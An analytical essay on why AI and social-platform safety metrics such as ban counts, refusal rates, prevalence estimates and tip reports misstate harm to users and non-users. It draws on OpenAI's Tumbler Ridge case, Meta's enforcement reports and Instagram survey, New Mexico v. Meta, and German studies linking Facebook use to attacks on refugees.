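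Misuse counts depend partly on how many reviewers a company employs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search. Suppose a team can review 1,000 flagged accounts a week and bans one in five of them. It will report 200 bans a week whether the software flags 2,000 accounts or 4,000, so the count will stay flat even if misuse doubles. If the company hires more reviewers, the count can rise even while misuse is falling.

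The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people, shows how much a misuse count can differ from the number of victims. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at her former school, injured 27 others, and then killed herself.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found that it broke the usage policy but saw no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

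A count of banned accounts would have risen by one in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the shooter's account. Judged by that count, the ban was a success, because OpenAI had detected misuse and acted on it. The shooting would have added nothing to the count, although finding the second account might have added one more. Eight people other than the shooter died, one for every 300 residents, and five of them were pupils at a school with 191 students.

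None of this shows whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Victims' families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI, alleging that it could have prevented the shooting, but those claims are unproven. US prosecutors have charged a man with helping to plan the attack. Whoever was at fault, a count of banned accounts would record one account and omit the 35 people who were killed or injured.

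Fraud can produce a larger gap between the number of misuse campaigns and the number of people harmed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a February 2026 threat report on accounts the company banned, describes a cluster of accounts that ran a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. A count of campaigns would include this scam once, although OpenAI said it likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Reuters (Sophia, 2026).

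The same case shows that a provider can sometimes estimate the number of victims as well as accounts, if its investigators look for them. But the whole loss can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because according to the threat report, such operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several AI models at different stages.

Child safety figures count reports and pieces of content rather than children. According to its transparency page, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the reporting line of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, from January to June 2026. These covered 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI explained with its equivalent figures for early 2025 that it may submit several reports about the same user or content, and that the total includes supplementary reports. Readers can't work out the number of children from the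 published totals, because one child could appear in hundreds of the items and one item could show several children. The center may be able to identify some of the children, since individual reports may contain information about the victim.

### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI changed its practices in ways that also affect its numbers. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. She also promised that the company would get better at detecting repeat offenders and periodically check the thresholds in the automated system. DW reported that OpenAI had since set up a direct contact channel with police.

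On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it gave no baseline. Even with a baseline, the figure would be hard to interpret, because more referrals could result from more threats, a lower threshold for referral, better software or a larger team. OpenAI had promised to work on at least two of these.

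According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Readers could learn much more from the referrals if the report also gave the number of accounts flagged, the number reviewed, and the date of every change to the threshold.

The October announcement included new limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. These limits should raise the refusal rate on requests about past attacks, but the increase will be the same whether the limits prevent several attacks or none.

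### How growth dilutes a rate

Abusive requests tend to increase as a product becomes more popular, so a provider might report them as a share of total use. Suppose the image editor's staff detect every sexualizing edit and publish the number as a share of all edits. Over the next year, the total number of edits doubles, while the number of sexualizing edits and the number of people shown in them both rise by half. The published share therefore falls by a quarter, even though more people are shown in sexualizing edits.

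| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Sexualizing edits | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of edits | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
| Pupils shown | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Share of pupils | 1% | 1.5% |

The published rate has correctly been reported as falling by a quarter, even though a pupil's risk has risen by half. The rate is a reasonable measure of how often an edit is abusive, and it could help engineers compare two versions of the safeguards. It is a bad measure of anyone's risk, because the extra billion harmless edits did not make the pupils any safer. The provider could lower the rate further just by adding a popular brightness button, since this would increase the number of harmless edits.

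Using people as the denominator helps only if the group is the right one. The rate for a whole population is the average of the rates in its groups, weighted by their size:

population rate = (group's share of population × rate in group) + (everyone else's share × rate among everyone else)

Pupils are 0.6% of the country's 50 million people, so in the first month their 1% rate adds 0.006 percentage points to the national rate. The other 1,000 people shown add 0.002 points, for a total of 0.008%. If the rate among pupils doubled to 2% a month, the national rate would rise only to 0.014%, which a reader would probably still consider tiny.

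### How large a sample has to be

The editor's staff would not detect every abusive edit, but they could estimate how common abusive edits are by having reviewers label a random sample, much as social platforms do. However, abusive edits are so rare that a sample can easily contain none.

If a fraction *p* of edits is abusive, the chance that one randomly chosen edit is harmless is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* edits in a random sample are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one abusive edit, this has to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

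*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In the example, *p* is 0.00002, so the sample has to contain about 150,000 edits.

A sample of 10,000 edits has an 82% chance of containing no abusive ones. If reviewers find no abuse in a sample of *n* edits, they can use the rule in reverse to put an upper limit of 3 ÷ *n* on the true rate, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 edits that limit is 0.03%, or 300,000 abusive edits a month, which is 15 times the real number. The reviewers could conclude only that there are fewer than about 300,000 abusive edits a month, and a press release that said "our review found no abuse" would leave that out.

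Reviewers need to find about 100 abusive edits, not just one, to estimate a rate that is usually within 20% of the true value. That means labelling about 5 million edits. These figures assume that the sample is random and that reviewers make no mistakes. Sampling active accounts instead of edits, for example, would change the calculation, because a few accounts may make most of the abusive edits.

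If a model refuses all 300 requests in a test set, its failure rate on requests of that kind could still be 1%. With 1 million attempts a month, that would mean 10,000 abusive edits. This assumes that the test set is a random sample of what abusive users type, which it almost never is.

### When the metrics overstate harm

The metrics can also overstate harm, most easily when they count blocked attempts as misuse. In the image editor example, the model refuses 980,000 of 1 million attempts a month. If the provider publishes the number of attempts it blocked as its misuse count, the figure will be 49 times the 20,000 sexualizing edits that were made. Some people whose attempts were blocked may have gone to another service, but the blocked attempts themselves produced no pictures.

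Wrongful bans also inflate misuse counts. Reviewers may ban a novelist who writes about shootings, or a parent who edited an innocent bath photo, and each ban is counted as a case of misuse.

Refusal tests can overstate how dangerous a released product is. Testers often send requests straight to the model, while the product may have a second filter that blocks an abusive picture before the user sees it. The test set may also contain elaborate tricks that few users would try.

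A fake nude of a celebrity is more likely to be reported than one of someone unknown, because when it spreads, strangers notice it, journalists trace it, and fans who have accounts report it. The provider might receive 5,000 complaints about one celebrity in the same month that it receives 120 about all the other targets, including school pupils. The total would then exceed the number of people harmed, and an analyst who treated it as a count of victims would overestimate the harm and learn almost nothing about the pupils.

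A scandal can have the same effect on ordinary people's reports. Suppose newspapers cover the image editor for a month, so that 60% of the people targeted learn of their images instead of 30%, and everyone who learns can guess which service made them. If the other shares stay the same, reports rise from 120 to 480. That is 12% of the people targeted, compared with 8% for harmed users, so the usual bias has reversed. The next month, the coverage stops and reports fall back to 120. The provider could present this as a 75% drop in complaints, though the editor harmed 4,000 people each month.

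## Comparing platform metrics with independent measures of harm

Complaints can rise or fall without any change in harm, so an analyst testing a metric needs a second measurement of the same harm that doesn't depend on the metric's reporting tool or detection software.

Criminologists have long had this problem. Police statistics leave out unreported crimes, which criminologists call the *dark figure* of crime, so researchers also ask random samples of people whether they have been victims. These surveys can capture burglaries that victims never reported to the police, although people forget things and get dates wrong.

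Content moderation on social platforms has the longest record of such comparisons. The platforms have published safety numbers for years, and lawsuits have made some of their internal research public. The best-documented case is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Counts of what a platform did

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures such as the amount of content they removed and the number of user appeals. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls these operational metrics and compares them to crime statistics, which leave out crimes that were never recorded. Evaluation metrics require someone to judge whether the platform's decisions were right. They include prevalence, *precision* (the share of removed content that broke the rules) and *recall* (the share of rule-breaking content that the platform caught). The act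 requires none of them, apart from "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, which Davy considers essentially meaningless so far.

In Davy's main example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The count alone doesn't show whether users posted more such content, Meta's software got better at finding it, or the software started removing innocent pictures. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the extra removals were probably mistakes. But many people with a good case never appeal, so an outsider can't calculate precision from the appeals.

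Meta has since started to publish estimates of its precision. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a different measure for an earlier period, reporting that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in a quarter. The second error rate is far lower mainly because its denominator includes hundreds of billions of posts that Meta left alone.

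Precision covers only what a platform removed. To learn about the harmful content that it missed, an outsider has to rely on prevalence.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

If Meta's reviewers find content that breaks the nudity rules in seven of 10,000 sampled views, its estimated prevalence is 0.07%. Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to be in the sample as a post that one person saw.

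Meta intended prevalence to reflect how often people see harmful content. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, explained that "the way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen". It compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) had already argued that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes.

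A big advantage of prevalence over a misuse count is that a platform can't lower its prevalence just by failing to look for abuse, because the sample can include posts that no software flagged and no user reported.

For the first half of 2026, Meta reported that prevalence had stayed about the same for most kinds of content. These were the exceptions:

| Content | Platform | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
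|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events.

Reported prevalence can also change when the content doesn't. Instagram's figure for nudity rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled content.

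In the same report, from March 2026, Meta announced it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could make the metric less independent. If similar models remove content and label the sample, both may miss the same posts, and the measured prevalence will be too low. Meta could check for this by having people label part of the sample without seeing the model's labels.

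An audit would not necessarily detect such a problem. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded, in an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), that they were fairly stated. EY judged the figures against criteria that Meta had specified, so the audit supports the calculations but not the choice of what to count.

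### When the number of views is a poor guide to harm

The 2019 rationale works well for harm to viewers. If a gory video upsets a certain share of the people who see it, doubling its audience doubles the harm. A count of removed posts would give that video the same weight as one that nobody watched.

Prevalence is a much worse measure of harm to the person in a picture. Suppose that users of the image editor post fake nudes of 3,000 pupils on a social platform with 10 billion views a month, and that 20 classmates see each one. Those 60,000 views are 0.0006% of the total. A single gory video with 6 million views would add 100 times as much to prevalence. Meta publishes prevalence as a range 0.01 percentage points wide, which is more than 16 times the share of views that the fake nudes account for. Reviewers would have to label about 500,000 randomly chosen views for a 95% chance of finding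 one of them.

Suppose the platform deletes each picture after 10 views instead of 20. The pictures' contribution to prevalence halves. The harm to the pupils may also fall, but probably by less than half, because 10 people at school have still seen each picture.

The number of views is an even worse measure of harm when someone acts on a post. If a user publishes a woman's home address and ten people read it, the harm depends mostly on whether one of them goes there. If a rumour leads a reader to attack refugees, the people harmed most may never have seen it.

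Reviewers also can't always recognize harm to the person a post is about. *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) explains that Meta's first prevalence figure for bullying covered only posts that reviewers could judge without more information, such as a report from the person targeted. The same insult may be a joke between close friends or abuse from a stranger. Similarly, a realistic nude picture may not show whether it is fake or whether the person agreed to it. The cases that only the victim could identify are therefore the most likely to be missing from prevalence figures.

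### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram surveyed a random sample of its users about their experiences on the app. The company called this the BEEF survey, after its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. About 238,000 people took part, although Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe the survey's design.

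The survey covered 22 issues, and each respondent answered questions about five chosen at random. For each issue, they could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all. Respondents who had experienced any of the five in the last week got follow-up questions about one of them, such as where on Instagram it had happened and what they had done about it. An existing survey focused on experiences that broke Meta's rules, while BEEF also included others.

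These are some of the results for users aged 13 to 15:

| Experience in the last seven days | Share |
|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Was the target of bullying | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls |
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 14.6% of boys, 27.4% of girls |
| Had at least one of the five experiences they were asked about | 54.1% |

The last row is the least informative, though it looks the most alarming, because the 22 issues included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. The press has published other figures. afridaynews' *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that 26% of users under 16 had in the last week witnessed hostility based on someone's race, religion or identity. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026), 19% of users aged 13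 to 15 reported unwanted nude or sexual images in a 2021 survey.

Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that bullying made up 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram in the quarter that began during the survey. In the survey, 14.4% of boys said they had been bullied. The first figure is a share of views and the second is a share of boys, so the gap between them does not show that Meta understated bullying more than 200-fold.

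Meta has objected to the survey on other grounds. In a deposition, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the survey was worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. DigiBanglaTech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026) reports that Stone also said the nudity figure came from asking users, not from reviewing posts. Meta also revised some of the first results downwards after reassessing them.

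Stone is right about the definition. The question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and a 14-year-old and a moderator could easily disagree about which messages qualify. The results by age also leave out about a third of the sample, because the survey asked for age last and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. The age figures would be too high or too low depending on whether people with bad experiences were more or less likely to keep going.

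Mosseri's objection is harder to reconcile with how the company used the survey. Instagram gave it to ordinary users and to a group from whom it had withheld recent changes, then compared their answers to see whether those changes had helped. It found a significant improvement for disturbing images and a significant decline for concerns about data privacy. The comparison can work even if people exaggerate, as long as both groups exaggerate equally. So a researcher could reasonably trust the comparison and still doubt that exactly 13% of young teenagers had received an unwanted advance. It is much less reasonable to dismiss the survey altogether, or to treat Stone's other point, that the survey asked people instead of reviewing posts, as a weakness, because asking people makes the survey independent of Meta's moderation.

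Meta also disputed an outside survey, calling it biased. TIME (2025) reported on the study, by child advocacy groups, in which nearly 60% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 said they had encountered unsafe content and unwanted messages on Instagram in the last six months. BEEF asked about only one week, so the two surveys' results could differ even if both were accurate. If 13% of children receive an unwanted advance each week, the share over 26 weeks could be 13%, if the same children receive them every week, or about 97%, if every child has the same independent risk each week.

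### Converting a share of views into a share of people

Someone who views many posts can have a high chance of seeing something rare. If bullying is spread at random and its prevalence is *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* views is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a prevalence of 0.055%, a person who views 100 posts a day has about a 32% chance of seeing bullying in a week (700 views). For a person who views 30 posts a day, the chance is about 11%.

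BEEF asked users whether they had seen anyone bully someone else. The share who had seen it in the last week ranged from 10.6% of those aged 45 and over to 31.1% of those aged 22 to 26. These figures nearly match the two calculated ones. The match is partly luck, because 100 and 30 are invented numbers and the survey counted leaving people out as bullying, which a reviewer would rarely see. But it shows that a prevalence of 0.055% and a survey result of 31% can both be correct.

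The conversion also depends on how the bullying is distributed. Suppose 1,000 people each view 1,000 posts in a week, and 550 of those 1 million views show bullying.

| How the 550 views are distributed | People who see bullying |
|---|---|
| One each to as many people as possible | 550 (55%) |
| At random | About 423 (42%) |
| Only to 100 people | 100 (10%) |
| Only to 10 people, 55 times each | 10 (1%) |

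Prevalence is 0.055% in every row, so it can't be used to tell a week when half the group saw one nasty comment from a week when ten people saw them constantly. A platform could use its existing view logs and a large enough sample to publish the share of users who saw such content at least once and the share who saw it ten times or more.

None of this gives the number of people who were bullied. A comment about one boy might get 40 views or none, and the formula covers only the people who see it. Prevalence also has no obvious equivalent for unwanted sexual advances. Among respondents who had received one in the last week, 68.6% said it happened in direct messages or chats, where there may be only one viewer.

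The contrast between BEEF and prevalence shows that a reader can't infer a teenager's risk from prevalence. It doesn't establish an undercount, because the two measures use different units.

### How concentrated exposure is

Researchers have measured the concentration of harmful content most often for misinformation and extremism. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, reviewed this work and concluded that most people see little of either, while a small fringe sees a lot. Some of the studies they cite found that:

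- 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election.
- 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.
- Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content from 2016 to 2019.

Content can reach many people while making up a small share of what they see. Budak and colleagues give the example of posts by Russian trolls, which may have reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Journalists usually quoted the first number. Budak and colleagues think it misled readers, because such a small share of what people saw was unlikely to have much effect on them.

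That is a good argument about mass persuasion, but it is weaker for rare acts of violence. Even if average exposure is close to zero, a few people could see such posts all day, and it might take only one of them to hurt someone. Budak and colleagues recommend holding platforms accountable for the tails of the distribution, where people consume the most extreme content and the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

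The review does not show how often this happens. It finds that the heaviest consumers mostly seek out such content, and that studies designed to test cause and effect often do not support claims that social media causes broader social problems. Most of the studies rate whole websites instead of individual articles, and lack good data on what people see in mobile apps. The studies come largely from the United States and Western Europe.

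The people in the fringe may not be the ones harmed, either. Someone who watches extremist videos for hours a day may enjoy them and then attack a stranger. No measure of exposure, however detailed, would include the victim.

### New Mexico v. Meta

In August 2026, a court considered whether Meta's prevalence figures had given the public enough information about the risks to children. New Mexico had sued the company in 2023. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the penalty at $375 million. On August 6, after a second trial, held without a jury, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance. The two judgments total $942 million, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

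The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that the enforcement reports in which Meta publishes prevalence did not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct Meta's misrepresentations (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026, findings 62 to 64). One reason was that few people would find the reports, because Meta's home page had no direct link to the site that hosts them and Meta did not show them to people signing up.

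The other reason was what the reports measure. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that they assess Meta's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems", not how common those problems are. This is true of some of the numbers, such as how much content Meta removed, but too strong for prevalence, which includes content that Meta's systems failed to detect. A better criticism is that prevalence includes only content that a reviewer can recognize as breaking Meta's rules, and averages it over all users. Either criticism supports the court's conclusion that teenagers couldn't learn their real risk from these reports.

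*Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026), written the day after the ruling, is mainly about averages. It describes a 2017 email exchange in which Mosseri wrote that 1.3% of people in the US spending at least 30 hours a week on Instagram "sounds like a lot". The researcher who had produced the figure replied that whether the group was big enough to justify a response was a judgment call. Lubin points out that the group contained about a million people.

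#### Reports that police can't use

Meta says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports about child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline in the last quarter of 2025 (Finding 39). This figure counts reports, and may not show how many children were protected or even how much abuse was found.

The commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, Jonathan Talley, testified that most of the reports his unit got from Meta were "junk tips" it could not act on. He also said that about 75% of Meta's reports required a warrant, a higher rate than for any other platform. Meta often sends reports that no employee has looked at, and the police then need a warrant to open them. These reports may still contain real evidence, but it takes longer to reach. Both figures come from one commander in one state, so we can't apply them to all 2.6 million reports.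 Still, the number of reports can rise without any more children getting help, and each unusable report takes police time away from the others.

#### The estimate of 70,784 children

The court also cited an independent estimate by Jennifer O'Brien, an expert on child sexual abuse, that 70,784 children in New Mexico experienced technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023. The court didn't explain her method in its finding. The figure is so exact that she presumably multiplied a rate by a number of children, and it could be wrong by thousands.

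The estimate also doesn't isolate the harm done by Meta, because children can suffer this kind of abuse through any app or device. The court found that Meta shares responsibility with companies such as Snapchat and TikTok. A witness for the state named Snapchat as the main platform for *sextortion*, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of a victim. To compare the estimate with Meta's numbers, an analyst would need to know how many of the cases involved Meta's products.

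An official in the same state unit testified that it receives dozens of CyberTipline reports a month about sextortion of New Mexico victims on Instagram. The estimate is equivalent to about 5,900 children a month. Most of the gap could be due to other platforms and other kinds of abuse, but some of it is probably unreported abuse, and nothing in the judgment separates the two.

#### After the judgment

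Meta says it will appeal the order, according to Lubin. If the order is upheld, Meta will have to give users in New Mexico a clearly visible way to report unwanted sexual advances and have a person review each report within 48 hours. Reports should then increase in New Mexico, even if the number of advances does not.

A separate case has gone further towards independent checks. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit by a group of states that does not include New Mexico. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the terms include an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the states. EY checked Meta's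 figures against Meta's criteria, but an auditor with this much access might also be able to ask for prevalence by age group, or for another survey like BEEF.

### From users to non-users

Most of this evidence concerns users. Instagram surveyed people with accounts, prevalence measures what users see, and the New Mexico judgment is mainly about teenagers on Meta's own apps. The evidence shows that averages can hide concentrated harm, but it only indirectly supports the claim that metrics undercount harm to non-users.

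If a platform's metrics reveal so little about a 14-year-old who opens the app every day, they probably reveal even less about one who has no account. Instagram could ask the user about her week, but it could never include the non-user in its sample. Some harms to non-users, though, might be easier to detect than some harms to users. Software can recognize a known image of child abuse whether or not the child has an account, while an unwanted advance to a user may look like an ordinary message.

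BEEF may have included some non-users in the strict sense, such as a boy with an account who learned that classmates had mocked him in a chat he wasn't part of. He could have reported this as bullying, but the published results don't distinguish him from a boy who received the insults himself. Harm to people without accounts could also have shown up in the answers about witnessing abuse. If 40 pupils saw a fake picture of a girl who had never used Instagram, all 40 could have reported seeing someone bullied, and the survey would have recorded 40 witnesses and no victim.

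## Linking recommender systems and social media to harm recorded offline

A girl who has never used Instagram can't answer its surveys, but if someone attacks her, the police may record it. Researchers can use records like these to look for harm from a platform without relying on the platform's own data.

Researchers start with a list of harmful events, with dates and places, compiled by someone other than the platform. Then they look for variation in people's exposure to the platform. Some towns use it more than others, outages cut people off from it for a while, and new rules change what it shows. If the events rise and fall with exposure, and nothing else explains the pattern, the platform probably contributed to them.

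A town with many far-right Facebook users may simply have many far-right residents, so researchers compare how attacks change over time in different towns, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that 100 towns with few Facebook users have 10 attacks on refugees in an ordinary week and 12 in a week when many people are posting angrily about refugees. In another 100 towns, which have many users, attacks rise from 10 to 18. The increase is 6 larger in the towns with many users, but people there could just be reacting more strongly to the news. Now suppose Facebook goes down in another week when people are angry about refugees, and both groups of towns have 12 attacks. The news is much less able to explain why the extra 6 attacks disappeared during the outage.

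### Attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) applied this method to Germany, where about a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016.

The list of attacks came from two non-profits, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl. It covers 3,335 incidents from January 2015 to early 2017, including 2,226 cases of property damage to refugees' homes, 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks. The federal government had disclosed nearly half of the incidents in answer to questions from a left-wing party, and the other sources included police reports and the press. The total works out to roughly 1,560 incidents a year, or one for every 640 recently arrived refugees, compared with one for every 52,000 residents of Germany. These figures count incidents rather than victims, but refugees are clearly the group at risk.

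To measure exposure, Müller and Schwarz used the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other German party. They identified 93,806 people who had interacted with the page and found home towns for 39,632 of them. From these, they calculated the number of AfD page users per resident in each of 4,466 municipalities. They also counted how many posts on the page contained *Flüchtling* (refugee) in each of 111 weeks.

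Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

attacks per refugee = β × (AfD page users per resident × refugee posts that week) + municipality effect + week effect + error

The municipality effect controls for anything that always makes a place more violent, and the week effect controls for anything that raises attacks across the country. A positive β means that when there is a lot of discussion of refugees on the page, attacks rise more in places with many AfD page users than in places with few.

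In weeks with many posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rise more in places with more AfD Facebook page users per resident. Müller and Schwarz give the example of Bochum and Hannover, which differ by about one standard deviation in AfD page users (2.86 per 10,000 residents). A week with many refugee posts has about 123 more of them than a week with few. The estimate of β is 0.369 with posts counted in units of 10,000, so the extra rise in attacks is 0.369 × 0.0123 × 2.86 ≈ 0.013. That is about 35% of the average attack rate, which is 0.038 in the same units.

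Müller and Schwarz tested whether the number of AfD page users in a place merely reflected local hostility to refugees. Once they accounted for page users, places with more AfD voters did not see a significantly larger rise in attacks. The result also held when they replaced the AfD's page with the German page for Nutella, whose fans have no obvious politics. Posts about Muslims or the EU on the AfD page didn't predict attacks on refugees. Adding 29 control variables reduced the coefficient β to 0.285, which is still substantial.

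The final version of the study came out in 2021. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) gives the study's main estimate as a 10% higher chance of an incident in a given week for each standard deviation increase in AfD page users. This is smaller than the 35% in the two-city example, partly because that example compares especially heated weeks with especially quiet ones.

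### What the outages add

Müller and Schwarz studied eight large Facebook outages and 313 cases in which a municipality had severe internet problems in a given week. They identified the internet problems from user reports on a German technology site, excluding any that lasted less than a day. During these problems, people in the affected places posted and commented less on the AfD's Facebook page, and attacks on refugees were 70% below average. Posts about refugees no longer predicted attacks there. In weeks with a Facebook outage, such posts no longer predicted a larger rise in attacks in places with many users of the AfD page.

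In the abstract of their May 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. They had dropped that phrase by June 2020, and in the published abstract they say only that they used the timing of outages to establish causality.

The weaker wording is justified because severe internet outages are rare. The data contain 3,335 incidents in about 496,000 municipality-weeks, or one for every 149. At that rate, we would expect only about two incidents across all 313 outages, so one or two more attacks during outage weeks could have changed the estimate a lot.

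Müller and Schwarz checked whether the result could be a coincidence by picking 313 municipality-weeks at random and treating them as outages. They did this 500 times, and about 3% of the random sets gave a result at least as strong as the real one, so a coincidence is unlikely but possible.

The Facebook outages cover far more attacks because each one affected the whole country, but there were only eight outages. The analysis also treats the entire week as an outage week, although Facebook outages tend to last hours. A few hours without Facebook seems unlikely to have prevented a week's worth of extra attacks.

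Flückiger and Ludwig (2025), in *The Structure of Online Social Networks and Social Movements*, also used local Facebook outages, to show that Black Lives Matter protests spread more easily between US counties with closer Facebook ties. This makes it more plausible that outages can reveal a social network's offline effects, but it doesn't retest the German result.

### Germany's content-removal law

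A new law can affect a platform for years, so researchers can study many more attacks than they can with an outage. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, became law in October 2017, and its penalties applied from January 2018. Large social media platforms could be fined up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report.

The law also made platforms publish figures on their moderation. Twitter received almost 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets. These figures don't measure whether attacks on refugees fell.

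Jiménez Durán and colleagues tested whether removing hateful posts prevents attacks, using 10,080 anti-refugee incidents from 2016 to 2019. They reasoned that if it does, attacks should fall most where more people had been seeing such posts. After the law, incidents fell in municipalities with many AfD Facebook users relative to those with few.

The size of the fall is less clear. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz's 2023 draft put it at 0.9 percentage points for every standard deviation of far-right social media use, while the 2024 version calls it a 1% relative reduction. A percentage point is a change in a share, such as a fall from 12% to 11%, and this study doesn't measure a share. The number comes from a coefficient of −0.009 on the *inverse hyperbolic sine* of the number of incidents in a municipality in a quarter:

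asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1))

Economists like this function because it behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for zero. In a city with dozens of incidents, a change of −0.009 means about 0.9% fewer incidents. But the average municipality had only 0.14 incidents a quarter, so most of the entries are zeros, and going from no incidents to one raises the function by 0.88. If the law mostly prevented single incidents in municipalities that would otherwise have had just one that quarter, the coefficient is equivalent to about 0.01 fewer incidents per municipality per quarter, or 7% of the average. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found a reduction when they used plain counts, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

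Another problem is the German federal election of September 2017, in which the AfD became the third-largest party in parliament. If far-right anger had faded after the election, attacks might have fallen in far-right areas even without the law. But places with more AfD voters had relatively more incidents after the election. Before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in places with many and few AfD Facebook users. Schwarz and Jiménez Durán's 2022 draft also found no significant fall in crimes that have little to do with online hate, such as theft and drug offences.

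This comparison can't give a national total because it measures only how the difference between places changed. If the law had cut attacks equally everywhere, the estimated effect would have been zero. So the researchers also built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries whose earlier hate crime figures resembled Germany's. Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. That figure includes hate crimes against anyone, not just refugees, and countries record hate crimes differently, so it is a rough estimate.

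The researchers used German figures for violent hate crimes instead of the figures that Germany reports internationally, which include online hate speech offences that the law could affect directly. With the international figures, they could have mistaken a change in the reporting of posts for a change in violence.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that removing posts under the law prevented attacks by making it harder for attackers to coordinate online, because the effect was twice as large for incidents with several attackers as for those with one. However, they could count the attackers in only 9% of incidents. Incidents with several attackers were also more common to begin with, so the proportional reduction may have been no larger. Survey data gave no sign of another possible explanation, that social media users became friendlier towards refugees.

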